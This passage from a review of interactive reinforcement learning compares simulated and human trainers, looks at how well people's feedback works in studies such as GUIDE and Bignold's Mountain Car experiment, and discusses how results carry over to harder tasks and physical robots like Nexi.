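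Across 20 agents per condition, the average reward in the empty room was 855 with no advice, 952 with suggested actions and 739 with replaced rewards. Agents with no advice received 1,000 for reaching the exit, while agents with replaced rewards received 800, so the lower average for replaced rewards does not show that this advice was harmful. As a share of the exit reward, the averages are 85% with no advice, 95% with suggested actions and 92% with replaced rewards. In the room with pillars, they are 90%, 98% and 96%. These shares are approximate because agents also received small rewards and penalties along the way, but they suggest that both kinds of advice may have helped.

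Using people would have taken a lot of their time. With both kinds of advice, the 20 agents needed 21.6 hours in the empty room and 13.1 hours in the other.

#### When people take over

Real people can do better or worse than simulated trainers. In Pac-Man, agents that learned from volunteers' labels scored higher than agents with a simulated teacher. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also describe a 2018 study in which Krening and Feigh had people train agents either with Advise's right-or-wrong labels or by telling the agent what to do. Instructions took less time, produced better agents and gave people a better experience. Tests with a simulated trainer could have compared the two kinds of agent, but not how people felt about training them.

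GUIDE uses a different kind of simulated trainer, a network that learns from one person's ratings and then takes over from them. It can pick up that person's leaning towards praise or blame, but it can't reproduce a standard that rises during the session. The researchers checked its predictions only by looking at examples from new runs, though they also showed that agents kept improving with its feedback.

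### Tests with ordinary people

According to *GUIDE*, most earlier studies of live training used fewer than ten people, often fewer than five. The method's designers were often among the trainers, and some studies used a trained policy instead of human trainers. The table above includes several larger studies, but in five of its 24 experiments the researchers supplied all the feedback.

Researchers are unusual trainers because they know which signals their algorithm can use and how quickly to give them, as COACH's co-author did with the button for long-lasting rewards. A study with only a few trainers can also miss a common problem. If a quarter of the population could not train an agent with some method, a study with five randomly chosen trainers would have a 24% chance of including none of those people. The chance would be 6% with ten trainers and close to zero with fifty.

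The GUIDE researchers had 50 trainers, so they could report the share whose agents had reached each of several target scores at different points in training, as well as the average result. In the two mazes, more people reached the targets with GUIDE than with the rebuilt Deep TAMER. In Bowling the two systems were close, but the scores are less reliable because the researchers tested each saved version of an agent on only one game of ten rolls, compared with 100 episodes in the mazes.

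#### Twenty students and an underpowered car

Bignold and colleagues directly studied the quality of people's feedback. They recruited 20 university students with no machine learning experience and gave them a five-minute introduction to Mountain Car, which included the best strategy.

Ten students judged the car's latest action as right or wrong, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. The other ten could make it accelerate left or right on the next step. Each student had half a second per step to respond, but could shorten or lengthen this time and stop whenever they liked.

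The suggested moves were almost twice as accurate as the judgements, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Bignold and colleagues think delay was the main cause. The best action in Mountain Car is nearly always to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so a suggestion to accelerate right is usually still correct one step late. A late judgement of "wrong" may be applied to a different action, because an untrained car changes its action often. This explanation is supported by the suggestions being least accurate near the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. Suggesting may also be easier, since a student can apply the same rule without checking what the car just did.

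Students who suggested moves also gave advice on more than twice as many steps as the other group (p = 0.04). Two other differences are weaker than the paper implies. The difference in the share of possible steps on which students responded had a p-value of 0.11, and the difference in how well they thought the car followed their advice had a p-value of 0.1146. Bignold and colleagues counted both as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, exactly the second p-value. Neither would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

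All ten students who judged the car gave more positive than negative judgements, and on average 66% of their judgements were positive. This agrees with Knox and Stone's earlier records, although the groups had different backgrounds and the feedback affected the agent differently.

The experiment does not show whether suggestions train better agents, because Bignold and colleagues did not set out to compare how well the cars learned. People can also judge an agent without knowing how to do the task themselves, but this advantage over suggesting did not apply here because the students knew the best strategy in advance.

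#### Outside the laboratory

The "ordinary people" in these studies are usually adults or students who have agreed to spend a short session concentrating on an agent. GUIDE's participants were paid and rated the agent continuously. Cobot's users had no such arrangement, and most gave little feedback. A household robot's owner would probably behave more like Cobot's users, at least once the robot was no longer new. A method that needs constant ratings may therefore work well with volunteers but be impractical at home.

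Mistakes also have different consequences outside a game. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that people become less willing to interact with an agent when its errors could damage property or hurt someone, which affects the amount and quality of their feedback. People who watch a simulated car fail to climb a hill don't face that risk.

### From one kind of task to another

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that results from simple test environments often fail to hold in more complex ones. Their main example is reward shaping, which people of all kinds found easy and effective in grid worlds but even experts found difficult and ineffective in Super Mario. The Mario evidence comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose participants wrote shaping functions as code. Rules that participants wrote instead for deciding which situations were alike sped up learning in a simulated football game but made it worse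 in Mario.

This is good evidence that coded advice gets harder to write as a game gets more complicated, but weaker evidence about live feedback. Harutyunyan and colleagues' volunteers also used Mario, and they improved their agent's score. They only had to press a key and did not have to anticipate enemies and gaps before the game began.

A fair test of whether a method works on other tasks would change the task but not the method or its settings. Few of the experiments in the table did this. Even GUIDE, which used one system for three games, assumed a different delay in Bowling than in the mazes. The paper describes its tasks as moderately complex and leaves highly complex environments to future work.

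Bahrpeyma similarly argues that a method tuned to a small set of game benchmarks can look more general than it is. Researchers also often create sparse-reward tasks by removing the dense reward from an existing benchmark. The environment may keep a smooth structure that makes the task easier to learn than one whose rewards are naturally sparse. Bahrpeyma recommends reporting results on the two kinds of task separately and testing each method with deliberately misleading advice. Behboudian and colleagues ran such a test using a bad expert, but only in a two-by-two grid.

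### Physical robots

Nexi, the robot that Knox, Stone and Breazeal trained, has a humanlike upper body and moves on wheels. According to MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, it measured its distance and angle to a marker that the trainer could move, and learned when to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. Knox and colleagues report that Nexi learned both to follow and to avoid its trainer.

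A trainer could, for example, teach the robot to follow the marker by approving when it turned towards the marker and moved forward, and to avoid the marker by disapproving of the same actions. With a coded reward, an engineer would have had to write a new formula or at least reverse a sign to switch between the two behaviours. Knox and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration that people could train several behaviours through numerical feedback alone without modifying the algorithm.

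Nexi's learning problem was small. TAMER had to predict approval from two measurements and four possible actions, whereas Deep TAMER had to learn Bowling from screen images. Because of the marker, Nexi also didn't have to find a person in a camera image. The experiment is therefore good evidence that TAMER can run on a real robot, but not that it can handle the full difficulty of seeing and moving in an ordinary room.

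A physical robot also raises problems of transparency, meaning how easily the trainer can tell what the robot perceives and intends. In Tetris, the trainer can see the whole board, but when a robot stands still, the trainer may not know whether it chose to stay or lost sight of the marker. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that people who misunderstand what an agent perceives can give it the wrong feedback. One remedy is to have the robot look at the objects it is considering, as in Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, where people gave more feedback when the robot's gaze showed that it was undecided.

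Other robot experiments also made the trainer's job easier. One of COACH's designers trained MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an experiment by Suay and colleagues in which people pointed out goals for Nao, a small humanoid robot, to explore. Guidance alone gave the best results and reduced the amount of feedback needed. The robot paused at every step to give the user time to respond, which a car in traffic or a drone in flight can't do. Pausing removes most of the uncertainty about which action the feedback refers to.

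Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training in simulation and moving the finished policy to a real machine, but the policy may perform worse there. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, all four policies, including the starting policy with no further training, succeeded 36% to 42% less often on the real arm than in simulation. The three trained policies still did better than the starting policy on the real arm. Nobody gave live feedback in that experiment.

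The tests of driving, flying and personal assistance described so far mostly took place in simulators, where a crash or excessive force harms nobody. Bahrpeyma's survey describes one exception, Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 system in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of extra reward terms as the learner improves. Its developers reported better results than with hand-designed rewards, in simulated navigation and with a physical vehicle driving off-road. Unlike Eureka, the program does not write the whole reward function.
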